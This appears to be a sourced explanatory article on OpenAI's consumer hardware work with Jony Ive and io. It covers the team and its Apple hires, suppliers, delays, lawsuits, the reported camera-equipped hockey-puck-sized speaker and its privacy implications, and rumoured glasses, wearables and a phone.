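In June 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that io was at least a year from offering any goods or services, and that the first product it intended to offer "is not an in-ear device". In a declaration dated 16 June, Tan said the prototype Altman had praised in the film was at least a year from going on sale. Its design wasn't final, he said, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device".

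The team had considered a much wider range of designs, including desktop and mobile, wired and wireless, and wearable and portable ones, according to a 12 June filing that *The Verge* covered in *OpenAI’s first AI device with Jony Ive won’t be a wearable*. It had also bought at least 30 sets of headphones from various companies. Marwan Rammah, an io engineer, ordered iyO's headphones in March 2025 with his work email address and had them sent to the office. He said the team wanted to understand the current state of audio products. Internal emails showed interest in custom earpieces, and OpenAI sought data from The Ear Project, an ear-scanning company that works with iyO, according to BGR's *Io's Mysterious ChatGPT Device Won't Be A Wearable*.

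According to the filing of 9 February 2026, OpenAI's first device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027", as the magazine Complex quoted it. OpenAI had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. The filing doesn't promise that the device will be ready by then or prevent OpenAI from unveiling it sooner.

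Lying to a federal court is risky, but these statements also suited OpenAI's defence and were carefully worded. Tan described one prototype, and the lawyers described the first product. Hankey said only that io had "no current plans" for a custom-molded earpiece, which does not rule out ordinary earbuds.

A team might buy 30 sets of headphones and then decide against making any, so 9to5Mac's conclusion that io "obviously plans" to release an in-ear device is too strong. But Altman's declaration describes the collaboration as developing "a family of devices", and OpenAI could sell earbuds or another wearable later without contradicting what it or Tan told the court about the first device.

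## Who designs and who builds the devices

Ive leads the device project from outside OpenAI. His firm, LoveFrom, designs the devices and decides how the whole range should look, and OpenAI's hardware group engineers them, according to Forlini and Herrera. By July 2026 the group had more than 400 employees. The group works in Jackson Square, across San Francisco from Mission Bay, where OpenAI's leaders and most of its other staff are based. Ive and Altman visit each other to keep up with progress.

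The engineers work across a courtyard from LoveFrom's studio, much closer to it than to most of the researchers who train OpenAI's models.

### From concept to factory

A device starts as a concept of what it should do and roughly what form it should take. Ive and Altman settled on the general idea together, and some OpenAI researchers are working on it too. OpenAI's job advert *Inference Technical Lead, On-Device Transformers* describes a "Future of Computing Research" team in its Consumer Devices group. Transformers are the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and "on-device" means they run on the product itself rather than in a data centre. OpenAI hasn't said who would decide if Ive and Altman disagreed about a concept.

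LoveFrom handles the next step, industrial design, which covers a product's shape, materials and feel. The division of work is not entirely clear, because OpenAI also has its own industrial designers, including Evans Hankey. OpenAI's *Hardware Exploratory* advert for engineers in Singapore describes close work with "industrial design" but doesn't specify whether that means LoveFrom, OpenAI's own designers or both.

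OpenAI does the engineering. According to the same advert, its engineers design, prototype and test the mechanical and electrical parts. They also review each design for manufacture and assembly, changing it until a factory can reliably make the parts and put them together. At this stage, a designer is most likely to learn that a curve is too expensive or a case too thin for its battery. It isn't public whether LoveFrom can refuse such changes.

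An operations group then prepares for production. OpenAI's *Operations Exploratory*, another Singapore advert, is for a manager who will arrange materials, factory capacity and tooling (the moulds and equipment needed for a particular product). The manager also tracks cost, schedule and yield (the share of finished units that work). Outside companies do the mass production.

These job adverts are good evidence of how OpenAI plans to divide the work, but they don't prove that anyone is doing those jobs yet. OpenAI has not said who gives final approval for mass production, or who will sell and repair the devices.

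### The people in charge

Tang Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer and held the same title at io. He spent 24 years at Apple, where he led the design of early Mac laptops and iPods before taking charge of product design for the original iPhone, according to Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*. By 2011 he oversaw the whole iPhone design team, and he later led design work on the Apple Watch. The Decoder says he oversaw production of Ive's designs, so the two men's roles at OpenAI are much like their old ones.

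Tan told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving, and Apple, unusually, let him stay through February 2024 to manage the handover. By then he was already working with Ive and Altman, Gurman writes. Tan's LinkedIn profile showed only a hardware startup in "stealth mode" until July 2025, when he changed it to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

An unnamed former colleague told Gurman that Tan was known for "moving fast, playing fast and loose and breaking things". OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a reply to Apple's lawsuit, says he was widely known as one of Apple's most innovative leaders. OpenAI employs Tan, and its hardware plans depend on him.

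Hankey succeeded Ive as head of industrial design at Apple and left in 2023 after a few years in the job. Apple had no obvious replacement, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). Her experience is the closest to Ive's among OpenAI's hardware leaders. But press accounts tend to identify her by her old job, so it is hard to tell how she and LoveFrom divide the design work.

Scott Cannon was a manufacturing manager at Apple until 2010, long before he helped to found io. His present duties at OpenAI are unclear.

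OpenAI put Peter Welinder in charge of the io founders in 2025. By February 2026, he had added "general manager" to his title of vice president, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware* (2026). Now that Tan is a chief officer, he may no longer report to Welinder. But Welinder told the court about OpenAI's decision on product names, which suggests that he still has a say in the business side of the devices.

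io Products itself still exists as a legal entity, and none of its founders runs it. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) identifies Brendan Herron, an OpenAI employee since 2023, as its chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer all at once. Apple cites this as a sign that io and OpenAI are really one business.

The most senior recruit since the merger is Paul Meade, who was in charge of Apple's Vision Pro headset. His move became public in June 2026, and Apple made him leave quickly, without a transition period like Tan's. Moon (2026), in *Apple executive in charge of Vision Pro is reportedly leaving for OpenAI*, says he is joining "to start a hardware division", which is puzzling because Tan already had one. Perhaps Meade is setting up a separate unit. Gurman calls him Apple's smart glasses chief, so glasses would be an obvious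 assignment, but OpenAI hasn't announced what he will work on.

Janum Trivedi, an interface designer who worked on the iPad's split-screen view and pointer gestures, joined the project in January 2026, according to Firstpost's *OpenAI exec confirms its first AI device to debut in 2026* (2026). The article attributes the hire to Ive's design studio in one sentence and to the "io" team in the next, so Trivedi's employer could be LoveFrom or OpenAI.

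At least one employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI went back to Apple after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

### Recruitment from Apple

Ive's designers were leaving Apple before OpenAI had a hardware business. About 14 members of his old team left between 2019 and the end of 2023, and only around half a dozen remained, according to the Bloomberg report in Fortune.

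OpenAI's purchase of io sped up Apple's loss of staff and spread it to more teams. The Information, drawing on ten current and former Apple employees and a review of LinkedIn profiles, found that OpenAI was hiring from Apple's design, manufacturing and supply chain teams. The Decoder's summary of that 2025 report puts the total at more than two dozen hires since the start of that year. They included specialists in cameras, audio, wearables and interface design. One of them, Cyrus Daniel Irani, had been at Apple for 15 years.

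By November 2025 the hardware group was hiring about 40 people in a month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in TBPN Digest's *OpenAI poaches ~40 Apple hardware engineers in a month* (2025). Many of the hires were Apple engineers according to the article's summary, although its headline implies that all 40 were.

Gurman attributes the moves to the chance to work on a successor to the iPhone and to better salaries and stock options than Apple's. Personal loyalty may be another reason. Most of the recruits came from the hardware engineering division under John Ternus, whom Gurman described in July 2026 as Apple's incoming chief executive. Some Apple designers had wanted Tan to get the company's top hardware job instead of Ternus when it was filled in 2021.

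Apple offered engineers on its iPhone Product Design team, which Tan used to run, retention awards of up to $400,000 each, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices*. The awards are restricted stock units, which employees receive as shares only if they stay long enough, so OpenAI has to offer more to make leaving early worthwhile. MacRumors doesn't say how many people were offered the maximum.

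Apple also sued. It alleges that OpenAI used job interviews to extract confidential information, which OpenAI denies.

### How many people, and how many from Apple

The OpenAI hardware group grew from about 55 people in May 2025 to more than 400 in July 2026. *OpenAI Goes All-In on AI Hardware*, a summary of a report by The Information, puts the group at more than 200 people around February 2026. If these numbers are right, it roughly doubled between February and July, when Forlini and Herrera wrote about it.

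Apple's complaint refers to "over four hundred former Apple employees now working at OpenAI", a figure that covers every department. OpenAI may accept roughly the same number, since an automatically generated summary on the Straits Times article attributes a count of 400 to the company.

Some coverage wrongly suggests that the hardware group consists almost entirely of people from Apple. Gurman writes that more than 400 former Apple employees came to OpenAI to work on next-generation devices. But The Information found that OpenAI had also been hiring Apple's AI researchers, who don't necessarily work on hardware. Apple's complaint says only that the hardware division hired "scores" of Apple engineers in the months after the merger. The total may also include people who, like Cannon, left Apple many years ago and so could hardly have been poached by OpenAI.

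The hardware group certainly contains a lot of Apple veterans, but the two figures don't reveal what share of it they make up.

### Suppliers and assemblers

OpenAI has turned to companies that already make Apple's products. In 2025 it signed an agreement with the Chinese manufacturer Luxshare to build its first device, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI is reportedly poaching Apple talent*, which cites The Information.

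Apple gave a different account in its July 2026 complaint, saying that OpenAI had "announced a partnership with Foxconn", the company that assembles iPhones, for its own production and had engaged Luxshare and another Chinese firm, Goertek, for components. The complaint doesn't cite a Foxconn announcement. Its footnote refers back to OpenAI's letter about io and an article from July 2025, so Apple's claim is weak evidence that Foxconn will assemble the first device.

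In August 2026 Luxshare's chief operating officer, Li Bin, told investors that customised products for "an overseas model company" were progressing very efficiently and would contribute noticeably to the next year's results. 雷科技's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, takes the unnamed customer to be OpenAI. The guess is reasonable, and Li's remark is unusually good evidence because it comes from a named executive in a company record.

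Reports from China became more specific in November. The National Business Daily's supply-chain sources said that Luxshare alone will assemble the first device and will also supply core components, according to IT之家's summary, *供应链确认OpenAI首款AI硬件年底启动出货，立讯精密等中国厂商深度参与* (2026). The newspaper expected shipments to begin at the end of 2026. OpenAI had told a court that no customer would receive the device before the end of February 2027, but the two dates don't conflict if the newspaper meant shipments from the factory, since OpenAI would need time to build up stock before the launch.

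Reports disagree about who will build a planned phone. In April 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo named Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturing partner. On 19 November the Securities Times, another Chinese newspaper, reported that the Foxconn subsidiary FIH had won the assembly order. The National Business Daily's source suggested that Luxshare may have passed up the work because of how it was allocating its resources. Kuo's information could have been right in April and out of date by November. Sunny Optical, a camera parts supplier, has orders for two OpenAI devices, according to MacRumors.

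Companies with this much experience of Apple's standards should be able to make what Ive's team designs, and a new hardware company would struggle to bring its own factory up to that level. But Apple is a much larger customer than OpenAI and is suing it. MacRumors cites Gurman's view that the lawsuit has made suppliers wary and discouraged Apple engineers from going to interviews. According to *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026), OpenAI accuses Apple in its countersuit of "unlawfully pressuring vendors" to stay away. If the November reports are correct, OpenAI has kept its main assembler despite any such pressure.

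### Prototypes and delays

When OpenAI bought io, the startup had little beyond concepts and early prototypes and was still "scrambling to settle on a compelling product strategy", according to people who spoke to Gurman. Yet in the film that week, Altman called a prototype he had taken home "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen" (Fortune, 2025). Both accounts may be accurate, because an impressive prototype can still be far from a finished product.

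The work then took more than a year. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI confirmed in November 2025 that it had completed its "first prototypes", which were presumably more advanced than Altman's. A source told Forlini and Herrera that the design of the first device was final by July 2026, while work on the rest of the family continued.

OpenAI originally aimed to ship the device before the end of 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). In January 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke of "something in the latter part" of the year, but added that OpenAI would "see how things advance". About three weeks later the company gave the court the February 2027 date. Lehane may have meant an unveiling, which can come months before shipping, but the shipping target had clearly slipped.

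OpenAI didn't explain the delay. Apple's lawsuit can't have caused it, because Apple sued five months after OpenAI gave the new date. A team that at least quadruples in a year loses time to hiring and training, and io's late start on a product strategy would be enough to explain a few months' delay. A delay of this length is also common for a first product.

### Does Ive's independence help?

Forlini and Herrera see a risk of inefficiency and "clashing visions and cultures" when several organisations shape one product, but they don't report an actual quarrel. A clash between designers and engineers is less likely because Tan and many of his staff are Apple veterans who already know how Ive works. As Palazzolo predicted, friction seems more likely between the hardware people as a whole and the rest of OpenAI, which moves faster.

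Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had spent eight years at Apple, arrived in January 2026. Soon afterwards, he told a former colleague that this "startup style company" would be "very hard in a couple months". Two weeks later he wrote, "This place is crazy", and added that people there used AI everywhere. OpenAI published the messages with its reply to Apple. They are jokes between friends, but they suggest that the hardware group works differently from Apple despite hiring from it.

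The argument for keeping Ive outside OpenAI is that nobody responsible for a budget or deadline there is his boss. He once nearly left Apple because its engineers treated design as a shell to fill cheaply. OpenAI's operations managers will have to watch costs and schedules closely, but they can't simply order LoveFrom to use a cheaper material. People who have worked with Ive say he also cares greatly about which projects carry his name. OpenAI paid billions of dollars partly for that name, so a threat to withdraw it would be hard to ignore.

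Ive has no boss, but that also means he has no formal authority. The 400 engineers work for OpenAI, and if the company decided to ship a compromised design, Ive could object or leave but could not overrule it. He made his best-known products as an Apple employee with Jobs's support, so they aren't evidence that an outsider can prevent this.

Independence could also divide Ive's attention, since he still runs LoveFrom. His friend Clive Grinyer doubts this is a problem and told Forlini and Herrera that Ive becomes so "laser-focused" on a design that "he basically hasn't got time for anything else". This is reassuring for OpenAI only if Ive is focused on its devices.

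## The speaker reported as the first device

Unnamed sources told two news outlets that Ive's first device for OpenAI is a small portable speaker with a camera and no screen. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. It has told a court that its first product won't go in the ear, and Tang Tan said that the prototype Altman praised wasn't a wearable. Both statements are consistent with a speaker, but also with many other devices.

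The speaker would be the first product from Ive and the former io team, but not OpenAI's first hardware. Constantin points out that in July 2026 the company began delivering Codex Micro, a keypad for programmers that it developed with the keyboard maker Work Louder.

### Three rounds of reports

In September 2025, The Information described a speaker without a display as one of several products in development, according to *OpenAI reportedly developing smart speaker, glasses, voice recorder, and pin* (2025), a digest of *The Verge*'s coverage. Three fuller descriptions followed in 2026. Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu published the first in The Information on 20 February. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg published the second on 14 July, days after Apple sued OpenAI, and the third on 6 August, after Brockman had spoken of a family of devices. The Star's *OpenAI’s new device will be hockey puck-sized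 and cost over US$300* (2026) reprints the August report.

| | The Information, 20 February | Bloomberg, 14 July | Bloomberg, 6 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Smart speaker | Smart speaker without a screen | Doughnut-shaped smart speaker without a screen, in metal |
| Size | – | Portable | Roughly that of a hockey puck |
| Camera and sensors | Camera, with face recognition for purchases | Camera and other sensors | Camera system, microphones and other sensors |
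| Battery | – | Rechargeable | Yes |
| Moving parts | – | Parts that move on their own | Parts that move on their own, partly to show when it is responding |
| Price | $200–300 | – | $300–400 |
| Shipping | February 2027 at the earliest | 2027 | 2027 |

A dash means that accounts of the report don't give the detail.

The speaker, the camera and a 2027 release appear in all three reports. Most of the differences between them are added details rather than contradictions. Gurman's July report added the battery and the moving parts, and the August report kept both and added the shape, size and metal, along with a set of lights.

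The reported price rose from $200–$300 to $300–$400. Android Authority (2026) put even the lower range at the premium end of the market. OpenAI may have raised the price to cover the metal and the moving parts, or the two outlets' sources may have seen different proposals. Gurman wrote only that OpenAI had "discussed" the higher range, so the price may still change.

Face recognition is in the February report but not in the August one. OpenAI may have dropped the feature, or Gurman's sources may not have mentioned it.

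The agreement on 2027 is weak evidence that the sources are right, because OpenAI had already given a court its earliest shipping date. Some outlets also got that date slightly wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026) gives February 2027 as the speaker's earliest shipping date, but the filing ruled out delivery before the *end* of February, which in practice means March or later. *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027*, from the German technology site heise, reported the filing's date correctly.

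The two outlets seem to have had separate sources. The Information attributed the price and the face recognition to two people with knowledge of the speaker, but only one described what the camera would capture. Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many. Gurman wrote both Bloomberg reports and may have relied on the same people each time, so the three reports are best counted as two lines of reporting. Both could still contain the same mistake if their sources attended the same internal presentation.

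Other coverage mostly repeats these reports. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera*, for example, takes its details from The Information.

A reader commenting on MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) suggested that OpenAI itself leaked the August details to draw attention away from Apple's lawsuit. This is a guess, but the timing is suggestive. Only a day earlier, OpenAI had told the court that it was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple", and Gurman's article made much the same point. If the leak was deliberate, the description of the speaker is probably accurate, but the sources' assurances that it uses no Apple secrets deserve less trust.

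### The size of a hockey puck

Notebookcheck turned Gurman's comparison into a measurement and gave the speaker a diameter of about 7.6 centimetres. That is the diameter of a standard ice hockey puck, which is three inches across and one inch thick. The volume of such a puck is

π × (3.81 cm)² × 2.54 cm ≈ 115.8 cm³.

Gurman's sources said only that the device was "roughly" the size of a puck. They also said it was shaped like a doughnut, so the hole would give it a smaller volume than a puck with the same outer dimensions.

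In February 2026, a hoax Reddit post claimed that OpenAI had pulled a Super Bowl advertisement for its device. The post included a video of the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing silver headphones and tapping a reflective puck. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian was among those who shared it, according to MacRumors. The puck's resemblance to the device Gurman later described is probably a coincidence, because earlier leaks had described a pocket-sized device without a screen, which limits the possible shapes.

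The price looks high for the speaker's size. Apple's HomePod costs $349, as Thurrott's *New Details Emerge on OpenAI’s First Smart Speaker* notes, and is much larger. OpenAI would be charging about as much for a speaker that must also fit a battery, a camera and moving parts. It is unlikely to sound better than the HomePod, so buyers would mainly be paying for ChatGPT and Ive's design.

### How final the design is

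In July 2026, a source told Forlini and Herrera that the first device's design was final, but did not describe the device. Gurman had written a week earlier that the exact plans could still change during development and the legal process. Both can be right, because a company has to settle the shape and main components before a factory can prepare to make them, but it can change the software and the price much later.

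Later news is mostly consistent with the design being finished. Gurman's sources said in August that OpenAI was pressing ahead at full speed, and according to the November reports from China, Luxshare was preparing to assemble the device.

Apple's lawsuit could still force a change. Apple has asked for an injunction and alleges that OpenAI misled one of its suppliers into using a confidential technique for finishing metal. Gurman found it unclear whether this allegation concerns the speaker, another product or an abandoned idea. If it concerns the speaker, OpenAI might need a different finish. On 27 November, OpenAI filed a countersuit in which it presents its devices as a threat to Apple's business, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

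### How it would work

People would use the speaker mainly by talking to it, much as they use ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone, but with more advanced models. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First AI Device Will Be a Portable Smart Speaker* (2026), a summary of the July report, names GPT-Live, a set of voice models that OpenAI had released that month. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, whereas older voice assistants wait for the user to finish before replying. It also makes sounds like "mhmm" to show that it is following.

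eWeek's *Rumor* cites an earlier report by The Information that OpenAI was working on an audio model that could talk over its user and handle interruptions better, for release in the first quarter of 2026. GPT-Live seems to be that model. If so, it came out at least three months late.

The speaker would control household appliances, play music, answer questions and respond to messages. According to Constantin, OpenAI staff call it a computer built for AI, not a speaker, and hope it will make busy people more productive. Its camera and other sensors would pass information about the room to the AI model, so a user could presumably ask about something on the kitchen counter without describing it. It would also learn about its owner over time, partly from personal information such as emails.

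Unusually, the speaker could start a conversation itself. According to heise, citing The Information, executives said at a presentation in the summer of 2025 that it could watch users on video and prompt them to do things that would help them reach their goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* gives the example of suggesting that a user go to bed early before a big meeting.

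To give that advice, the software would have to find the meeting in the owner's emails or calendar, use the camera or microphones to tell that the owner was still up, and judge whether an interruption would be welcome. A mistake at any step would make the advice feel like nagging. The last step may be the hardest, since even close relatives misjudge when to interrupt.

The moving parts would help show when the speaker was responding and make it seem more alive than a stationary one. Gurman didn't specify in his August report which parts move or how.

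Neither of Gurman's reports describes a speaker that can move by itself, so its owner would have to carry it from room to room. "No one wants a companion they need to lug around," Gruber objected in Daring Fireball's *Gurman on OpenAI’s Upcoming Hardware Product* (2026). He thinks such a device should either move on its own, like a droid in *Star Wars*, or be wearable.

"Lug" exaggerates the effort of carrying a speaker the size of a puck. People carry books and mugs around the house without complaint, but a phone with ChatGPT on it is usually closer to hand.

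### Compared with an ordinary smart speaker

OpenAI's speaker would combine a camera with a battery and moving parts, and it would sometimes speak first. Ordinary smart speakers from Amazon or Google usually stay plugged in on a shelf and wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", before carrying out a command. Some models have a camera, generally alongside a screen.

Conversation alone may not set OpenAI's speaker apart for long. Amazon and Google have both added newer AI to their speakers, and in June 2026 Google released one designed for Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* that critics liked the Google speaker's more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and could get confused. OpenAI could run into the same problems, which a better casing wouldn't fix.

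Quiroz-Gutierrez found a closer precedent in ElliQ, a companion device for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. It looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and becomes more personalised with use. Several times a day it offers a joke or asks a question, and it can track appointments, heart rate and blood pressure. ElliQ's customers may be glad of the company, but the busy people OpenAI has in mind may have less patience for a device that starts conversations.

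Without a screen, the speaker would have to rely on speech, which is a slow way to compare ten flights or follow a recipe. Users would often reach for their phones instead, a habit that Altman and Ive hope to weaken. Humane's pin, which also relied on voice, drew complaints about slowness and overheating before HP bought the company for $116 million and discontinued the product. A speaker has the advantage over a pin that it can stay plugged in and doesn't have to be worn.

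### What it would collect at home

An ordinary smart speaker mostly sends its maker speech that follows the wake word, so people have usually chosen to address it, apart from accidental activations. A device that offers unprompted advice has to collect information that nobody has deliberately given it. According to The Information's source, the speaker's camera would let it take in objects on a nearby table and conversations around it. Those objects could include private items, such as a bank statement or a packet of pills.

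Combining different kinds of data reveals more than any one kind alone. Video might show that someone is awake at three in the morning, and their emails might show why. Altman and Ive have been open about wanting this breadth of data. In November 2025 they described a device that would know everything its user had ever thought, read and said, according to heise, and Altman promised "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life".

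The owner chooses to buy the speaker and connect an email account to it, but a dinner guest has no such choice and may not realise that the metal ring on the shelf contains a camera. Face recognition would not solve this, because the software has to examine a face before it can tell that it isn't the owner's. The guest's privacy depends on whether the software then discards the image.

Portability makes the privacy problem worse, because people can learn to avoid a fixed camera that covers one room, but this one could be put anywhere. Gurman's August report mentions a nightstand as one likely spot.

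Children would live with the speaker without having agreed to it, and the younger ones wouldn't understand what it was. A child could easily come to confide in an object that has a personality and moves as though it were alive. Parents might want to know what their child had said to it, while the child might reasonably want to keep that private. If the speaker uses face recognition to check who is buying, though, it should prevent the familiar problem of young children ordering toys by voice.

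Adults in the same home could also use the speaker against one another. If it remembers conversations, its owner might be able to ask it what a partner or flatmate had talked about that afternoon. OpenAI could use separate profiles to prevent this, but conversations in a shared room would still be hard to keep private.

### Safeguards and OpenAI's answer

The clearest safeguard in the reports is the set of lights, which would show when the speaker was listening. Gurman's sources said the lights were also meant to make interactions feel more personal.

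It's hard to see how the lights would work if the speaker gives unprompted advice. A speaker that detects its owner is up late must already have been sensing the room. If the lights stay on whenever it senses anything, they may be on all day, and people will stop noticing them. If they come on only during a conversation, they will be off for much of the time the speaker is collecting information. The lights may also not indicate anything about the camera.

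The Information compared the speaker's face recognition to Apple's Face ID, but only in what the feature does. Apple keeps Face ID data on the phone, while OpenAI might store its data differently, so the comparison doesn't yet show that the speaker would offer similar privacy.

Processing on the device would help more, because video that never leaves the speaker can't leak from a data centre. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to run models on its consumer devices, so it evidently plans to do some processing there. But its most capable models need far more computing power than a puck-sized speaker could provide, so the device will probably send at least some of what people say to OpenAI's servers.

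Forlini and Herrera rank devices that record people at home among the riskiest for privacy. They quote Elena Wagenmans, whose company, TAYA, makes an AI necklace. She said people wonder whether an AI device is recording them, and "it's really uncomfortable to have to ask that question". The discomfort is real, though Wagenmans has a commercial reason to raise it because TAYA's necklace has no always-on mode.

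Gary Sheng, founder of the AI agency Hyperagent Labs, doubted that Ive's design could solve the problem, saying "a beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit." Part of that distrust concerns Altman, whom OpenAI's board briefly dismissed in 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Among MacRumors readers, the most popular comment on the July report was a sarcastic one about giving a data-hungry company an always-on microphone, though these readers are not a neutral sample on an Apple rival.

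Forlini and Herrera's article includes OpenAI's reply to Apple's allegations but no reply to these critics. OpenAI also declined to discuss its product plans with Bloomberg. Altman came closest to answering the critics in November 2025, eight months before they spoke, when he said of the device, "You trust it over time". The remark describes how he hopes customers will feel but doesn't offer a safeguard.

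OpenAI seems to have considered how people will react. Gurman reported that the company sees a speaker as a way to ease into the market at a time when always-on gadgets such as smart glasses have raised privacy concerns. This makes some sense because a speaker at home doesn't film strangers in public, though it would spend far more time with the people it does film, in the place where they are least guarded.

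The reports don't establish how long OpenAI would keep recordings, whether it would train models on them, or whether an owner could switch off the camera and still use the speaker's other features. Once the speaker is on sale, buyers will be able to see whether it has a shutter over the lens, but they will have to rely on OpenAI's statements about what happens to the recordings.

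## The phone, wearables and other products in the reports

OpenAI's other reported devices are less certain than the speaker. Since 2025 the press has described a device worn around the neck, a pin, a voice recorder, earbuds, glasses, a lamp and a phone. OpenAI has not confirmed any of them, and some may be earlier versions of the same product.

### The pocket-sized device of 2025

In April 2025, before OpenAI bought io, The Information reported that io was considering a "phone" without a screen and AI products for the home. According to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's Latest Project Could Be an AI 'Phone' Without a Screen* (2025), people close to the project insisted it was "not a phone", and io had not yet settled on a concept.

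Altman was more specific at a staff meeting on 21 May, the day OpenAI announced the purchase. According to Calcalist's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, he said the device would be small enough for a pocket or a desk and fully aware of its user's surroundings and daily life. He called it a "third core device" to go with a MacBook Pro and an iPhone. He said it wouldn't be a wearable such as glasses, because Ive was sceptical of those. According to Quartz, he also spoke of rolling out 100 million devices and adding $1 trillion in value to OpenAI, more than three times the company's valuation at the time.

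Altman was trying to excite his employees, so the sales figures deserve little weight, but he had no obvious reason to mislead them about the device's form. The "third core device" he described probably became the speaker, since both are small, lack a screen and take in their surroundings. However, a metal object the size of a hockey puck would be awkward to carry in a pocket.

### Devices to wear

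A day after the meeting, Ming-Chi Kuo, a TF International Securities analyst best known for what he learns from Apple's suppliers, described a device worn around the neck. He said the prototype was slightly larger than Humane's pin and compared it to an iPod Shuffle, Apple's tiny music player. It had cameras and microphones but relied on the user's phone for computing and a display, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI and Jony Ive’s AI product slated for 2027 launch*. Kuo expected mass production in 2027, probably in Vietnam.

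This seems to contradict Altman and Tang Tan, who told a court in June 2025 that the prototype Altman had praised wasn't a wearable. But Kuo, as quoted by iClarified, was more cautious than the headlines. He called the neck "one of the intended use cases" and warned that the design might change. He may have heard about the same pocket-sized object or one of the many other designs the team tried.

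In September 2025, The Information reported on a pin, glasses and a voice recorder as well as the speaker. *The Verge* treated them as separate products, but TrendForce, which got the story through a Chinese news site, listed the same three as possible forms of a single device that was still a prototype. The Information left out the pin and the recorder when it described OpenAI's plans again in February 2026. Forlini and Herrera still mentioned a pin that July, but only as a rumour.

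The most specific claim about earbuds, relayed by The Decoder without a launch date, is that OpenAI's hardware team is developing an audio wearable called "Sweetpea" to compete with Apple's AirPods. The iyO lawsuit had already shown that io was interested in such products, but not that it planned to sell one. In a July 2026 overview, MacRumors mentioned only "potentially earbuds".

### Glasses and a lamp

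A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Information in February 2026 that they included "possibly smart glasses and a smart lamp". Reuters relayed that the glasses were unlikely to be ready for mass production until 2028. The Decoder reported that the lamp had reached the prototype stage but had no clear launch date. By July both were still well behind the speaker, and MacRumors noted that OpenAI might cancel some of its later products.

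Glasses make more commercial sense than Altman's remark about Ive suggests. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, said in January 2026 that companies were shipping around 10 million pairs of AI glasses a year and would probably reach 100 million a year in 2026 or 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses, so Amon has a commercial interest in a high forecast. OpenAI has hired Paul Meade, who worked on Apple's glasses. But if OpenAI can't start production before 2028, rivals such as Meta will have had years to improve theirs.

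No report explains what the lamp would do. A lamp would be a good place for a camera that feeds images to an AI model, because it has mains power and the camera would have a good view of the desk.

### Kuo's reports of a phone

Kuo reported on 27 April 2026 that OpenAI was developing a smartphone, although earlier reports had said it had no such plans. He named Qualcomm and MediaTek as chip partners and said Luxshare would help design the phone and be its only manufacturer. OpenAI would settle the specifications and suppliers by early 2027, and mass production would begin in 2028.

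Kuo said these details came from his own research among suppliers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm* makes clear that the "AI agent phone" is his interpretation of them. A supplier can know which chip a customer wants without knowing what the software will do.

About a week later, Kuo moved his forecast for the start of mass production up to as early as the first half of 2027. He now thought MediaTek would probably be the only supplier of the processor, a customised version of its Dimensity 9600, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s iPhone competitor now targeting 2027 launch*. He suggested that OpenAI was moving faster because it wanted a good story for investors before its stock market listing and faced growing competition in agent phones. Kuo may have received better information that week, but such a large revision so soon suggests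 that his first date was not very firm.

Kuo's shipment estimates changed even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI is building a phone that would make apps obsolete* reported that he projected 300 to 400 million phones a year if the product succeeded. That is more than either Apple or Samsung sells, at about 230 million iPhones and 220 million Galaxy phones a year. In May, Kuo estimated about 30 million for 2027 and 2028 combined, an average of 15 million a year, or roughly a fifteenth of Apple's iPhone sales.

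The larger number may be a misreading. iClarified's *OpenAI Developing 'AI Agent' Smartphone to Rival iPhone by 2028 [Kuo]* (2026) covers the same April note without mentioning a shipment target, but discusses what would happen if OpenAI aimed at the high-end segment. Kuo could have meant that this whole segment amounts to 300 to 400 million phones a year. OpenAI has never sold a phone, so even 30 million would be a lot.

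Neither chip company confirmed Kuo's report, though Qualcomm's shares rose as much as 13 per cent before the market opened. Amon's earlier remarks confirm that Qualcomm has worked with OpenAI, but they don't support the claim about a phone. He told Axios in January that Qualcomm had "been working with" OpenAI. In an interview recorded before Kuo's report, he told Fortune (2026) that the devices AI companies were developing to replace the smartphone would be "things you wear".

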